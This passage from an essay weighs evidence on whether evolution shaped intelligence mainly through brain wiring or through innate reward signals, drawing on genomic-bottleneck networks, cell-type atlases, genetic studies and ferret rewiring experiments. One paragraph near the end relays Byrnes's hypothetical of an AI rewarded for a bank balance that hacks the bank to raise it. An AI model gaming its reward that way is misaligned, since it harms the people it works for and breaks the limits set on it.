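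The arithmetic shows that the genome is too small to specify the brain synapse by synapse, but it has plenty of room to specify parts, cell types and wiring rules. This doesn't show that evolution used the room that way. Patel pointed out that code for reward functions can be compact too.

### Zador's argument for innate wiring

Zador thinks animals owe most of their behaviour to inherited wiring rather than clever learning. He starts from the amount of data that artificial networks need. One system that answered questions about pictures trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, to collect that many in her first year, so children clearly don't learn to see this way.

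Many AI researchers concluded that children must be very good at learning from unlabelled experience, but Zador replies that this can't be the whole explanation, because some animals need almost no experience. Spiders, for example, are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents.

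Selection has an obvious reason to favour such abilities. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a study that Zador worked on, use a simple model of survival:

p(t + 1) = p(t) × [1 − α(1 − c(t))]

Here p is the chance that the animal is still alive at time t, c is the share of tasks it gets right, and α is how dangerous a mistake is. If α is 0.1 per day, an animal that gets 98% of tasks right from birth has a 94% chance of surviving 30 days, while one that stays at 50% has a 21% chance. Learning would narrow the gap, but only for animals that live long enough to learn.

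In Zador's view, inherited circuits provide a scaffold for what an animal learns. An animal can inherit a tendency to look for fruit trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the animal is in a particular place, and they form a map the first time a pup explores outside the nest. The ability to form the map is innate, but its content depends on the rat's surroundings.

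The hippocampus is better evidence than the spider for the argument from conserved brains. A spider that hunts without practice must have inherited a lot of brain design, but that doesn't make it good at learning or at solving unfamiliar problems. In the rat, the inherited structure of the hippocampus helps the animal learn.

Zador's conclusions about machines have held up less well. He wrote that artificial networks couldn't approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, and that only a machine "structured similarly to a brain" could match human abilities. Language models have since far surpassed a four-year-old in language and reasoning, and their design has little in common with a brain's.

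### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Even if short rules could specify a useful network, such rules still have to be found. Shuvaev and colleagues built an algorithm to search for them. It uses a large network that performs a task and a much smaller one that represents the genome.

1. Every neuron in the large network gets a label made of ones and zeros, a bit like a list of which molecules it carries.
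2. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and predicts the weight of the connection between them.
3. The large network trains on the task for a short time, which changes its weights.
4. The small network trains to predict the new weights.
5. The small network's predictions, which are only approximate, replace the weights of the large network, and the cycle starts again from step 3.

After many rounds (500 for the simplest task), the small network can fill in a large network that works before it has had any training of its own. In principle the search minimises this quantity:

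J = E₀(G) + γ · H(G)

E₀ is the large network's error before training, H is the amount of information in the genome G, and γ sets the penalty for a larger genome. In practice, the researchers chose a size for the small network and then reduced the error as far as they could.

For handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 parameters and the small networks that generated it had 1,973 in total, a 322-fold compression.

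| Task | Compression | Performance before training | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% correct | 98% after ordinary training, 10% by guessing |
| The same | 1,038 times | 79% correct | The same |
| Sorting colour photographs into 10 categories | 92 times | 76% correct | 89% after ordinary training, 10% by guessing |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | About 3,500 times | Nearly as good as a trained network | |
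| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9 times | Nearly as good as a trained network | A random network flails about on the spot |

When the team shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, performance fell to chance, so the network's ability depended on which neurons connected to which, not just on the sizes of the weights.

However, the compressed networks were not better learners. On the photographs, they started at a higher level and then improved along the same curve as a network that had started from random weights, as if they had skipped the early part. This surprised Shuvaev and colleagues. It matters for the argument's fifth premise because a genome can evidently give a network a lot of knowledge without improving its ability to learn, so evidence of innate skill is not necessarily evidence of intelligence.

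Compression helped more when the task changed, but not always. Networks that started with weights generated for digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than networks that started with random weights. But weights generated for the photographs cut training on pictures of house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. This was as good as copying the full set of weights, although the small networks had 92 times fewer parameters.

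Most of the useful transfer came from the early layers, which detect simple visual features. When the team generated only the first layer and left the rest random, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 when they copied the first layer directly. Generating only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch.

The cheetah results are the best evidence for Zador's idea that a small genome is an advantage. Networks trained the ordinary way often made the cheetah tumble or glide on its back, which earned a good reward for speed. The compressed networks learned only to run normally. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered much faster because they had no strange movements to unlearn.

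Shuvaev and colleagues don't present the algorithm as a realistic model of evolution. The algorithm puts the weights that the large network learns back into the genome, as if children inherited what their parents had practised. It also follows the slope of the error, which natural selection can't do. The small network always generates the same weights from the same labels, whereas real development involves chance.

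The researchers also supplied the large network's layout, including the convolutional filters for the photographs, so the compression figures cover the weights but not the rest of the design. Even the best figure is less than a hundredth of what the brain would need. A larger network should be easier to compress, because doubling the number of neurons quadruples the number of possible connections but adds only one binary digit to each label.

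### Rules for connecting copies

Brains contain many repeated units, and evolution often seems to have added more of them. Suryanarayana and colleagues proposed that this happened in the basal ganglia. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) combines this copying of units with the method of Shuvaev's team.

Their network reads a string of ones and zeros, one digit at a time. It has to report whether the sum of the last two digits is odd or even, then do the same for the last three, and so on up to the last N. A module of 20 to 80 neurons first learns the two-digit version. The researchers then add a copy of the module for three digits, another for four, and so on. The copies have identical internal wiring, so the new information is in the links between one module and the next and the connections that read out each answer.

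If the network learns the links directly, the number of parameters grows roughly as N × M², where N is the number of modules and M is the number of neurons in each, so each new module of 80 neurons adds 6,400 weights. Hamidi and colleagues instead had a small network generate every link from the sending neuron, the receiving neuron and the module's place in the chain. The total number of parameters then barely changed as the task got harder.

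The small network did this by repeating nearly the same links. The correlation between the links of different modules was 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 when the network learned them directly. The generated networks were also more robust to random damage to their links if their modules had fewer than 60 neurons.

This makes it more plausible that a brain could gain new abilities by copying a part and reusing the rule that connects it. But the task suits the method unusually well, because each step repeats the one before. Some of the small networks also took a long time to start learning, depending on their random starting values. The experiment again used backpropagation in place of evolution.

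### How a growing brain follows the rules

No part of an embryo reads a wiring plan. The rules take effect through what each cell can detect around it.

Chemical gradients can put large numbers of nerve fibres in order. Fibres from the retina carry a receptor called EphA, in amounts that depend on where in the retina they started. The tectum contains ephrins, proteins that bind the receptor and repel the fibre, in concentrations that increase towards the back. The more EphA a fibre carries, the nearer the front it stops. Neighbouring points in the retina therefore connect to neighbouring points in the tectum, although no fibre has an individually specified target.

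Proteins on the cell surface help a fibre choose a partner once it arrives. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, build this into an artificial network. They write the table of weights W as a product of three smaller tables:

W = X · O · Y

X records how active each gene is in each sending neuron, Y does the same for the receiving neurons, and O records how much each pair of genes contributes to the strength of a connection. With 1,000 neurons and 20 genes, W has a million entries but O has only 400.

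*Rewiring an olfactory circuit by altering cell-surface combinatorial code* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how few proteins it can take to match neurons with their partners in a real brain. Fruit flies have about 50 types of smell-detecting neuron, and each type connects to its own type of partner. The team considered ten surface proteins, some of which attract matching cells while others repel. Ten proteins that are each either plentiful or scarce could in principle distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 types.

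They then changed five of these proteins in one type of neuron, which detects a male scent that normally stops males from courting each other. Two changes made the neurons repel their old partner, one removed the repulsion between the neurons and a new partner, and two adjusted the attraction. Nearly all the fibres switched to the new partner, which belongs to a pathway that promotes courtship. The new connections worked, and the altered males courted other males much more often.

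This result bears on the argument's second premise, that evolution had enough variation to replace the brain's structures. In flies, at least, a brain can form a different circuit without its development failing, so developmental constraint is a poor explanation for why that circuit normally stays the same. But changing any one protein had only small effects on this connection or sent the fibres somewhere else. A lineage that acquired the five changes one at a time would pass through several partly rewired stages, which selection might remove. The experiment also swapped only one partner for another, a much smaller change than rearranging the parts of a brain.

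Neurons also refine their connections by firing before they receive sensory input. In many young mammals, waves of activity cross the retina before the eyes open. Neighbouring cells fire together, and connections active at the same time get stronger, which sharpens the map that the gradients laid out. The genome can therefore specify some of the brain's training data as well as its wiring.

Human neurons organise some of their early activity without input from the senses. Tjitse van der Molen and colleagues recorded from human brain organoids and found that neurons fired in structured sequences. They found similar sequences in slices of cortex from newborn mice, but not in cultures grown from cortical neurons that had been separated from one another, so the sequences seem to depend on how the tissue assembles itself.

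UC Santa Cruz (2025) suggested in its announcement of the study that the brain comes with instructions for navigating and interacting with the world. That goes well beyond the evidence, because the organoids had no eyes or muscles and nobody has shown that the sequences represent anything.

### What DNA differences between people reveal

Researchers can also look for brain design in the genome by comparing people. In a genome-wide association study, they test millions of common DNA variants to see whether each one goes with a slightly higher or lower value of some trait.

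The ENIGMA consortium used brain scans of 51,665 people to find 187 stretches of DNA associated with the surface area of the cortex and 12 associated with its thickness, according to *Causal associations between chronic heart failure and the cerebral cortex*, which reuses the data. *ENIGMA and global neuroscience*, a 2020 review, reports that each stretch linked to a brain measure accounts for only 0.1% to 1% of the variation between people. *Being a morning man has causal effects on the cerebral cortex* reports that all common variants together, including those too weak to identify individually, explain 34% of the variation in total surface area and 26% in average thickness.

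The surface area and thickness of the cortex seem to have largely separate causes. *Mapping the structure and microstructure of the adolescent brain* links the genetic variants for area mostly to growth before birth, and those for thickness more to later changes such as synapse remodelling. *Genetic insights into human cortical organization and development through genome-wide analyses* found no sign that either affects the other. This fits an older theory that area depends on how many columns of cells the cortex has, and thickness on how many cells are in each column.

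Cognitive test scores show the same pattern of many small effects. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that common variants explain about 20% of the differences between adults' scores and rare variants in protein-coding DNA about 1%. In twin studies, the estimate for all genetic influences rises from about 20% in infancy to 60% in adulthood.

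Researchers can add the small effects into a single score for each person:

score = Σ βᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the number of copies of variant i that someone carries (0, 1 or 2), and βᵢ is its estimated effect. Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*, found that such a score predicted almost none of the differences in cognitive ability in infancy but 12% of them by early adulthood. In 6,495 British children, Malawsky's team also found that the association between such scores and IQ strengthened with age, while the association between rare damaging variants and IQ weakened. But the association with the scores shrank when the team accounted for the parents' DNA, so some of it probably reflects upbringing or other family differences rather than the child's own biology.

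*Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* reports a correlation of about 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence, so brain volume accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in intelligence between people.

### Why these studies miss the shared design

None of this shows that the brain's shared design matters little, since genetic architecture describes only how people differ. In the simplest model, a variant contributes this much to the variation in a trait:

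variance = 2p(1 − p)β²

Here p is how common the variant is and β is its effect. If everyone carries the same version, p is 1 and the contribution is zero, however large β is.

Selection makes the problem worse, because it keeps the most harmful variants rare. In a hypothetical example, one variant changes a test score by 0.02 standard deviations and makes up half of all copies of its gene, while another lowers the score by 3 standard deviations but makes up only one copy in a million. The harmful variant's effect is 150 times as large, yet it contributes less than a tenth as much to the variation in scores across the population.

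Real data show the same tendency. Malawsky and colleagues report that broken copies of a gene tend to lower cognitive scores more when selection has acted more strongly against them. The genes that matter most for cognitive scores are therefore among those that vary least.

Comparisons between species and studies of severe malformations have revealed many of the genes that build the cortex, according to *Mapping the genetic architecture of cortical morphology through neuroimaging*. In lissencephaly, for example, young neurons fail to reach their proper places and the cortex stays nearly smooth. Most people with the condition have severe intellectual disability. A study of common variants in healthy adults could easily miss the genes responsible, since hardly anyone in its sample would carry a broken copy.

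Lissencephaly is good evidence that human intelligence depends on neurons ending up in an orderly arrangement, but much weaker evidence that they have to be arranged in layers. The mutations that cause it disrupt the layers without replacing them with another arrangement that works. Other arrangements can support intelligence, since crows are intelligent and have neurons grouped in clusters.

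## The view that evolution's main contribution is the learning signal

The human genome has room for both many wiring rules and a long list of rewards. Marblestone and Byrnes suspect that much of what evolution built into the brain consists of rewards. If they are right, the ancient parts of the brain may matter to intelligence mainly through the signals they generate, which would cast doubt on the argument's fifth premise.

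### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes's online series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, last revised in January 2026, divides the brain into parts that "learn from scratch" and parts that don't. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever people can.) A part learns from scratch if its early output is useless to the animal and becomes useful only through learning during the animal's life.

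| | Learning subsystem | Steering subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Main parts | Cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum | Hypothalamus and brainstem |
| Share of the human brain | More than 90% | Less than 10% |
| Early in life | Random output, such as twitches | Working reflexes and drives |
| What the genome specifies | Learning rules, layout and settings | Particular reactions to particular conditions |

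The steering subsystem contains specific rules that no general principle predicts. They resemble the part of a tax program that lists which form each state requires, which a programmer has to write rule by rule. When an animal is undernourished, for example, the steering subsystem produces hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduces fertility and sensitivity to pain.

On this view, a squirrel's cortex and a human's run vaguely similar learning algorithms, and they learn different skills mainly because they get different rewards. The human brainstem might reward high social status, while the squirrel's rewards burying nuts in autumn. Byrnes calls this example oversimplified. Similarly, a single AI algorithm can master either chess or Go, depending on its rewards and data.

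The division may also explain why mammals have two visual systems, one in the cortex and one in the superior colliculus. The neuroscientist David Linden considers the duplication clumsy design left over from evolution, but Byrnes thinks an engineer would want both systems. A dark shape expanding overhead is often a bird of prey, and a mouse needs to run the first time it sees one. The genome can connect the running circuit to a crude detector in the brainstem, where the wiring is the same in every mouse, but not to the "bird" neurons of the visual cortex, because experience determines which neurons those will be.

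Byrnes admits that this sounds a little like MacLean's triune brain. But MacLean thought the reasoning part of the brain was new, whereas Byrnes thinks the first vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems. He suspects the learning subsystem is older still, because the insect mushroom body also learns from scratch and may share an origin with the cortex.

Byrnes does not think that rewards explain everything about intelligence either. The telencephalon, most of which belongs to what he calls the learning subsystem, makes up 22% of brain volume in frogs, 45% in crocodiles, 51% in chickens, 77% in certain parrots, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans. He concludes that flexible behaviour requires a greatly enlarged learning subsystem, so he agrees with the advocates of scale about the differences between species.

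### From a spider to the word "spider"

People care about many things that didn't exist when their drives evolved, such as debt and exam grades. No gene can attach a reward directly to the neurons that represent debt, for the same reason that no gene can attach a reaction to a mouse's cortical "bird" neurons. So any theory that puts motivation in the hypothalamus and brainstem has to explain how learned ideas set off innate reactions. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes uses the fear of spiders to show how this could work:

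1. An innate detector in the brainstem responds to a simple pattern, such as a small shape that skitters. A centipede can set it off too, and a spider that sits still may not.
2. The detector triggers innate reactions. The person becomes jittery, the eyes and head turn towards the movement, and attention goes with them.
3. Meanwhile the cortex recognises the spider, using neurons that have learned to represent spiders in general. These neurons also become active when the person hears the word.
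4. A predictor, probably in the amygdala or a nearby part of the striatum, receives signals from many cortical neurons. It learns which of them tend to be active when the innate reaction occurs.
5. Later, someone says there is a spider behind the person. The detector has nothing to respond to, but the cortical "spider" neurons become active, the predictor responds to them, and its output triggers the innate reaction.

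A simple version of the learning in the fourth step is:

p = Σ wᵢxᵢ

change in wᵢ = a · (s − p) · xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the activity of cortical neuron i, wᵢ is the strength of its connection to the predictor, and p is the prediction. The training signal s is 1 when the innate reaction occurs and 0 when it doesn't, and a is the learning rate.

As an illustration, suppose a is 0.2, every weight starts at zero, and a person's first spider jumps out from an exercise bike. The weights for "spider" and "exercise bike" both rise to 0.2. Ten uneventful rides then lower the bike's weight to about 0.02, while nine more spiders in other places raise the spider's weight to 0.89. The word "spider" alone now produces 89% of the full prediction, although the predictor never trained on the word. It generalises because the cortex has already learned that the word and the animal belong together, so the weight learned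 from the animal also applies to the word.

In Byrnes's account, the same rule need not weaken the fear every time someone has a harmless conversation about spiders. If the steering subsystem has no evidence of its own, it can use the predictor's output as its reaction. Then s equals p, the error is zero and the weights don't change. He also proposes that the predictor learns only while the person attends to what is in front of them, so merely imagining a spider doesn't change the weights. Without the shift of attention in the second step, someone who was daydreaming about a singer when a spider appeared might learn to fear the singer.

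Byrnes adds in comments on the work that a real spider generally provokes a stronger reaction than expecting one. We would expect this if the word causes a reaction only through a prediction.

Byrnes is very confident about the detector and the predictor, and somewhat less confident about the role of attention. He isn't sure that the detector is in the superior colliculus itself, and he has criticised the methods of some studies of this question. Marblestone finds the theory persuasive, but in an essay for the magazine Asterisk he describes it as "far from validated in its details". The theory at least shows that a short innate rule could produce a fear with a broad range of triggers, so a small genome could still specify sophisticated rewards.

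### Marblestone's case for richer learning signals

In the interview with Patel, Marblestone complained that AI researchers prefer mathematically simple error measures, such as how well a model predicts the next word. He thinks evolution may have built many different ones, which train different brain areas and switch on at different ages, together working like a curriculum. In his Asterisk essay, he argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules, and have explored training signals the least.

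Animals can be expected to have intermediate rewards, because an animal whose only feedback was whether it survived and reproduced would get that information too late to use it. Food and warmth are rewarding long before they affect how many offspring an animal has, and play is rewarding although the skills it teaches may not matter for years.

In 2012, Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman used a computer model to show how infants could learn something difficult from simple signals. They proposed that infants start with an innate detector for events in which one thing makes another move. The thing causing the movement is often a hand, so infants can use the detector to learn to recognise hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so an infant that can also find faces can then learn to tell where someone is looking. The model doesn't prove that infants learn this way,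 but learning this way wouldn't require a description of gaze direction in the genome.

Animals also provide evidence of specialised learning signals. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises until its own song matches. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note came closer to the memorised version. The same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a potential mate, which keeps the song stable. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons that signal to different compartments of the mushroom body, so each compartment could learn to predict something different.

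These examples are good evidence that brains use many learning signals, and that some depend on what the animal has already learned. They are much weaker evidence that signals matter more than design, because neither shows what would happen to a bird or a fly with the same signals but a differently arranged learning system.

When Patel brought up the dense packing of neurons in primate brains, Marblestone conceded that the architecture, the folding and the properties of the neurons may have changed. He also thinks language may have required new long-distance connections, perhaps between regions for hearing and memory, although a small number of genes might have been enough. But he leans towards the view that the cortex already had the potential for such abilities, and that new social instincts made a larger cortex worth having.

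Marblestone also told Patel that nobody knows which learning rule the cortex uses or what it learns to predict. He is interested in the possibility that any area of cortex can predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas a language model natively predicts only what comes next. If that is right, some of the brain's advantage would come from its learning algorithm and architecture. Patel suggested another explanation, that the brain may represent sights, sounds and words in a form that makes them easier to combine. Marblestone replied that these questions are all mixed up together. That is a fair answer, but it makes it hard to single out the reward functions as the source of the brain's advantage.

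### Where the brain's cell types are

Counts of cell types are the most concrete evidence for the signal view. In 2004 the neuroscientist Richard Masland estimated that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 cell types, and many researchers expected the greatest variety there. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint, reviews recent atlases of the whole mouse brain that classify neurons by their RNA. The atlases list thousands of types, with the greatest variety in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum (the part of the basal ganglia that includes the globus pallidus). The cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum contain far more neurons, but these are mostly repeats of the same types with modest local differences.

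The preprint explains this pattern with Byrnes's two subsystems. A general learner can grow by adding copies of a standard unit, while each innate drive or reflex needs its own specialised neurons. The relationship it proposes is a power law:

T = c · Nᵇ

T is the number of cell types, N is the number of neurons, and c is a constant. The preprint proposes that b is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. If b were 0.1, ten times as many neurons would come with only about 1.3 times as many types. If b were 1.2, they would come with about 16 times as many. (These values of b are invented.)

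Several teams have found that cell types are unevenly distributed, so the result is solid. Other experiments link some of the specialised cells to particular motives. Researchers have produced thirst, itching and nausea in rodents by stimulating specific groups of cells. Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus or midbrain has made patients feel despair or shame.

But the claim that the variety exists mainly to generate rewards is an interpretation. Much of the brainstem controls bodily functions. The preprint gives the example of swallowing, which requires a circuit that activates dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinates them with breathing. Such a circuit may well need unusual neurons, but it isn't a learning signal. An atlas of cell types can't show how many types help to train the cortex rather than control bodily functions such as swallowing. The thalamus is also among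 the most varied regions, and the preprint assigns it to neither subsystem.

The scaling law goes further beyond the data, because counts from mice only show how regions differ within one species. To find out how the number of cell types changes as brains evolve, researchers would need comparable counts from many species. Even if the number of types in the learning subsystem stayed about the same, we know the types themselves changed a good deal, because most of the excitatory neurons in a chicken's pallium have no close match in a mouse.

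A part with few cell types can still have an important design. Marblestone points out that the code for an AI model with eight layers is hardly longer than the code for one with three. But a design that takes little code to specify can greatly affect how well a network learns. In the experiment by Bencomo and colleagues, the convolutional network learned unfamiliar characters far better than the perceptron, even though an engineer can describe the difference between the two in a few lines.

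The preprint credits Byrnes with inspiring the idea and helping during the writing, so it isn't independent support for his theory. It also acknowledges discussions with Marblestone. The atlases are independent evidence about cells, but this interpretation of them comes from the same small group.

### Whether a simple reward would be enough

Another version of the signal view needs no elaborate steering subsystem. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that we can understand intelligence as "subserving the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment". Even a very simple reward might suffice in a rich enough environment. They imagined an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use tools and persuade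 people to help.

This conflicts with Marblestone's view more than it first appears. If a reward as simple as a count of pebbles can produce general intelligence, evolution didn't need hundreds of specialised rewards to make animals intelligent. It might have needed them only to make animals learn the right things quickly enough to survive.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to the assumption that a single number can represent everything an animal needs. Suppose an animal can choose among three feeding sites. The first scores 10 for food and 0 for safety, the second 0 for food and 10 for safety, and the third 4 for both. If the reward is a weighted sum, it equals:

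reward = w · food + (1 − w) · safety

The third site always gets 4, whatever the weight w, and one of the other two always gets at least 5. So the animal never chooses the third site, although it is the only one that offers both food and safety. The example rules out weighted sums, but not every single-number reward. An animal whose reward was the smaller of the two scores would choose the third site.

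The biological part of the objection is stronger. Evolution may select for a single result, reproduction, but animals learn from separate drives for food, water, warmth and company, and the value of each depends on the animal's condition. For salt alone, the body has taste receptors, signals from swallowing and sensors in the blood. Vamplew and colleagues also point out that dopamine mostly signals whether a reward was better or worse than expected, so it isn't the single reward that the hypothesis requires. But they accept that a single reward could produce some abilities, including learning and imitation.

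Other critics reject more of the hypothesis. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls it "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and says it offers no specific evidence. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that reward maximisation can't explain perception, language or imitation. Byrnes, in an essay also titled *Reward Is Not Enough*, argues that the main reward signal doesn't train much of the brain. The early stages of vision and hearing, for example, seem to learn by predicting their input.

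Sutton's explanation makes the hypothesis a much weaker objection to the fifth premise. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), the psychologist Stephen Hanson asked him why the paper said so little about how an agent builds a model of the world. Sutton replied that reward is enough to specify the problem, but not the solution. An agent still needs some way to learn, and the hypothesis doesn't imply that every design would learn equally well.

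Byrnes takes a position between Silver's group and Marblestone. He divides innate drives into those that an intelligent system needs and those that just happen to be part of human nature. The necessary drives probably include curiosity, at least early in learning, and perhaps an inclination to pay attention to people and speech. Without that inclination, a curious learner might spend its life studying the shapes of clouds. He counts compassion, guilt, disgust and the fear of spiders among the unnecessary drives. He argues that some people lack several of the usual social instincts but can still master science and make elaborate plans.

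If he is right, most of the steering subsystem's complexity determines what an animal wants and contributes little to its intelligence. The variety of cells in the hypothalamus would then be weak evidence that reward functions explain human intelligence, even if all those cells helped to generate rewards.

Byrnes is mainly interested in what the division implies for the goals of AI systems. If a company builds an AI that learns the way the cortex does, its programmers still have to choose the rewards. They might choose something obvious, like an increase in a bank balance. Byrnes expects this to work until the AI is capable enough to raise the balance by hacking the bank. Human drives such as compassion might make a safer starting point, but nobody knows how the brain implements them, and developers don't need them to build a capable system. He therefore expects such AI to have dangerous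 and inhuman motives unless researchers first learn how to design better rewards.

### Does the cortex start without content?

The signal view is most plausible if the cortex begins without useful content. In support of this, Byrnes can point out that much the same cortical tissue handles vision, language and planning. This uniformity is easier to explain if each area learned its job from the signals it received.

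Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker disagree. They think natural selection equipped the mind with mechanisms specialised for particular problems, and that a general learner would have too much to learn in too little time. The maps of place that Zador cited in young rats are also evidence of early organisation, as are neurons in the visual cortex that respond to lines of a particular orientation even in animals that have never seen anything.

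Byrnes could answer that waves of activity in the retina have already given these neurons some training. They may have, but then the starting point of training is hard to define. An engineer sets an artificial network's initial weights before training begins, whereas an embryo's neurons fire and adjust their connections while others are still growing into place, so the brain is never both complete and untrained. So it is partly a matter of definition whether the effects of the retinal waves count as innate content or early learning.

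A better answer to the objection about time is that a learner can start with random weights and still learn quickly if its design suits the problem, as a convolutional network does with images. Byrnes says that the learning subsystem has an innate architecture and innate learning algorithms. But this answer supports the fifth premise, because if the cortex starts without content and still learns efficiently, the way it is built must be part of the reason.

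### Why conservation can't decide between design and signal

An engineer can change a network's error measure by editing one line of code, without changing the network. In a brain, the learning signal has to come from neurons too. To reward an animal for eating, evolution has to build neurons that detect food and connect them to the neurons that learn. As Marblestone told Patel, this probably takes special cell types, or at least special wiring rules. The circuits that generate the learning signal are therefore part of brain design, so the slogan that the brain's secret is its reward functions and not its architecture contrasts two things that overlap.

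The circuits that generate the learning signal are also conserved. The ancestors of vertebrates probably had a counterpart of the hypothalamus, and lampreys and mammals have the same connections between the habenula and the dopamine neurons. Byrnes and *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* both describe the two subsystems as ancient.

The persistence of the vertebrate brain plan can't show whether the shared parts matter mostly because of how they learn or mostly because of the signals they generate. Suppose conservation is 90% likely in either case. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the fact that the parts are 500 million years old is no reason to change one's opinion on this question.

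Comparing brain parts gives mixed support to the view that evolution's main contribution is the learning signal. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, which belong mostly to the steering subsystem, have kept their basic plan since the first vertebrates, while the pallium, which belongs to the learning subsystem, has changed dramatically. But the striatum is also in the learning subsystem, and lampreys already have its main kind of neuron. The steering subsystem has changed too, since even the midbrain has gained new cell types fairly recently. The basal ganglia span both subsystems, because Byrnes counts the striatum as part of the learning subsystem and parts of the pallidum as steering. Anyone who cites the basal ganglia as an example of conserved design has to specify which contribution they mean.

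The spider example is more helpful here than the age of any structure. Two people could have identical spider detectors and innate reactions but different wiring. In one, the predictor receives signals from the whole cortex, and in the other, only from the early stages of vision. Both would get the same training signal each time they saw a spider, but only the first could learn to react to the word "spider". If Byrnes's theory is correct, a difference in wiring changes what a brain can learn even when the innate signal stays the same, which is the fifth premise. The theory also implies that the wiring would be useless without the detector, because the predictor would have nothing to learn from.

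## Animal experiments that change wiring or experience

Species differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to separate the effects of wiring from those of the learning signal. Researchers can come closer to separating them by altering one animal's brain or upbringing and comparing the animal with ordinary members of its species.

### Vision in the auditory cortex

The thalamus sends signals for sound and vision to the cortex through separate relays. Ferrets are born with such immature brains that a surgeon can connect the eyes to the relay for sound before that relay's fibres have grown into the cortex. According to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, Schneider pioneered this approach in newborn hamsters, and others later used it to send visual input to the relays for sound and touch.

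Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, operated on ferrets one day after birth. They destroyed the superior colliculus, where many fibres from the eyes normally end, and cut the sound relay off from its usual input. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the relay, which passed visual signals to the auditory cortex along its normal connections.

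When the ferrets were adults, the team showed them striped patterns at different angles and measured activity across the cortex. In a ferret's visual cortex, neurons that prefer the same angle form patches, and the patches meet around points called pinwheels. The rewired auditory cortex also had patches and pinwheels, but they were less orderly.

| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
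|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for particular angles | Strong | Equally strong | No response to the patterns |
| Pinwheels per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | None |
| Patches of neurons connected to a single spot | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Regular spacing of those connections | High | Intermediate | Low |

Mriganka Sur told MIT News that the rewired cortex had "less graceful organization" than the normal visual cortex. One possible reason is that some properties of the auditory cortex are inherited and visual input can't override them. Another is that the input differed from normal visual input, because most of it came from a class of retinal cell that contributes little to normal vision in the cortex. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Later work in Sur's laboratory found that the incoming fibres arranged themselves along a chemical gradient already present in the sound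 relay, so the input didn't create all the order by itself.

Laurie von Melchner and colleagues then tested whether ferrets rewired on only one side of the brain could see with their auditory cortex. The ferrets learned to go one way when they heard a sound and the other way when they saw a light with the normal side of the brain. When the researchers then showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went the way they had learned for lights. If they had experienced the light as a sound, they should have gone the other way (Mind Hacks, *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard*, 2006). They could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones through the rewired pathway, though less sharply than through the normal one.

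When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets mostly stopped detecting light on that side but still responded to sounds. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept this as powerful evidence that the rewired region caused the behaviour, but they object to the claim that it had turned into visual cortex. Detecting a light doesn't require neurons that prefer particular angles, so the test doesn't show that the ferrets used their new map. The auditory and visual cortex also have similar basic circuits, and nobody knows whether the operation would have worked if the visual input had gone to the prefrontal cortex.

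The ferret experiment is good evidence that what a region of sensory cortex represents depends heavily on its input, as Byrnes would expect of the learning subsystem. But it gives little reason to think the region's design doesn't matter, because it swapped one region for another of nearly the same design. It can't show how a differently designed region would have handled the same input.

A related experiment does show that wiring affects learning. Normal mice learn to fear a sound that precedes an electric shock faster than they learn to fear a light, probably in part because the sound relay connects directly to the amygdala. In 2004 Jessica Newton and colleagues, also working with Sur, sent visual input through the sound relay in mice. The rewired mice learned to fear a light faster than normal mice did. Both groups had the same light and shock, so the difference in learning came from the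 wiring. This directly supports the argument's fifth premise, although only for a very simple kind of learning.

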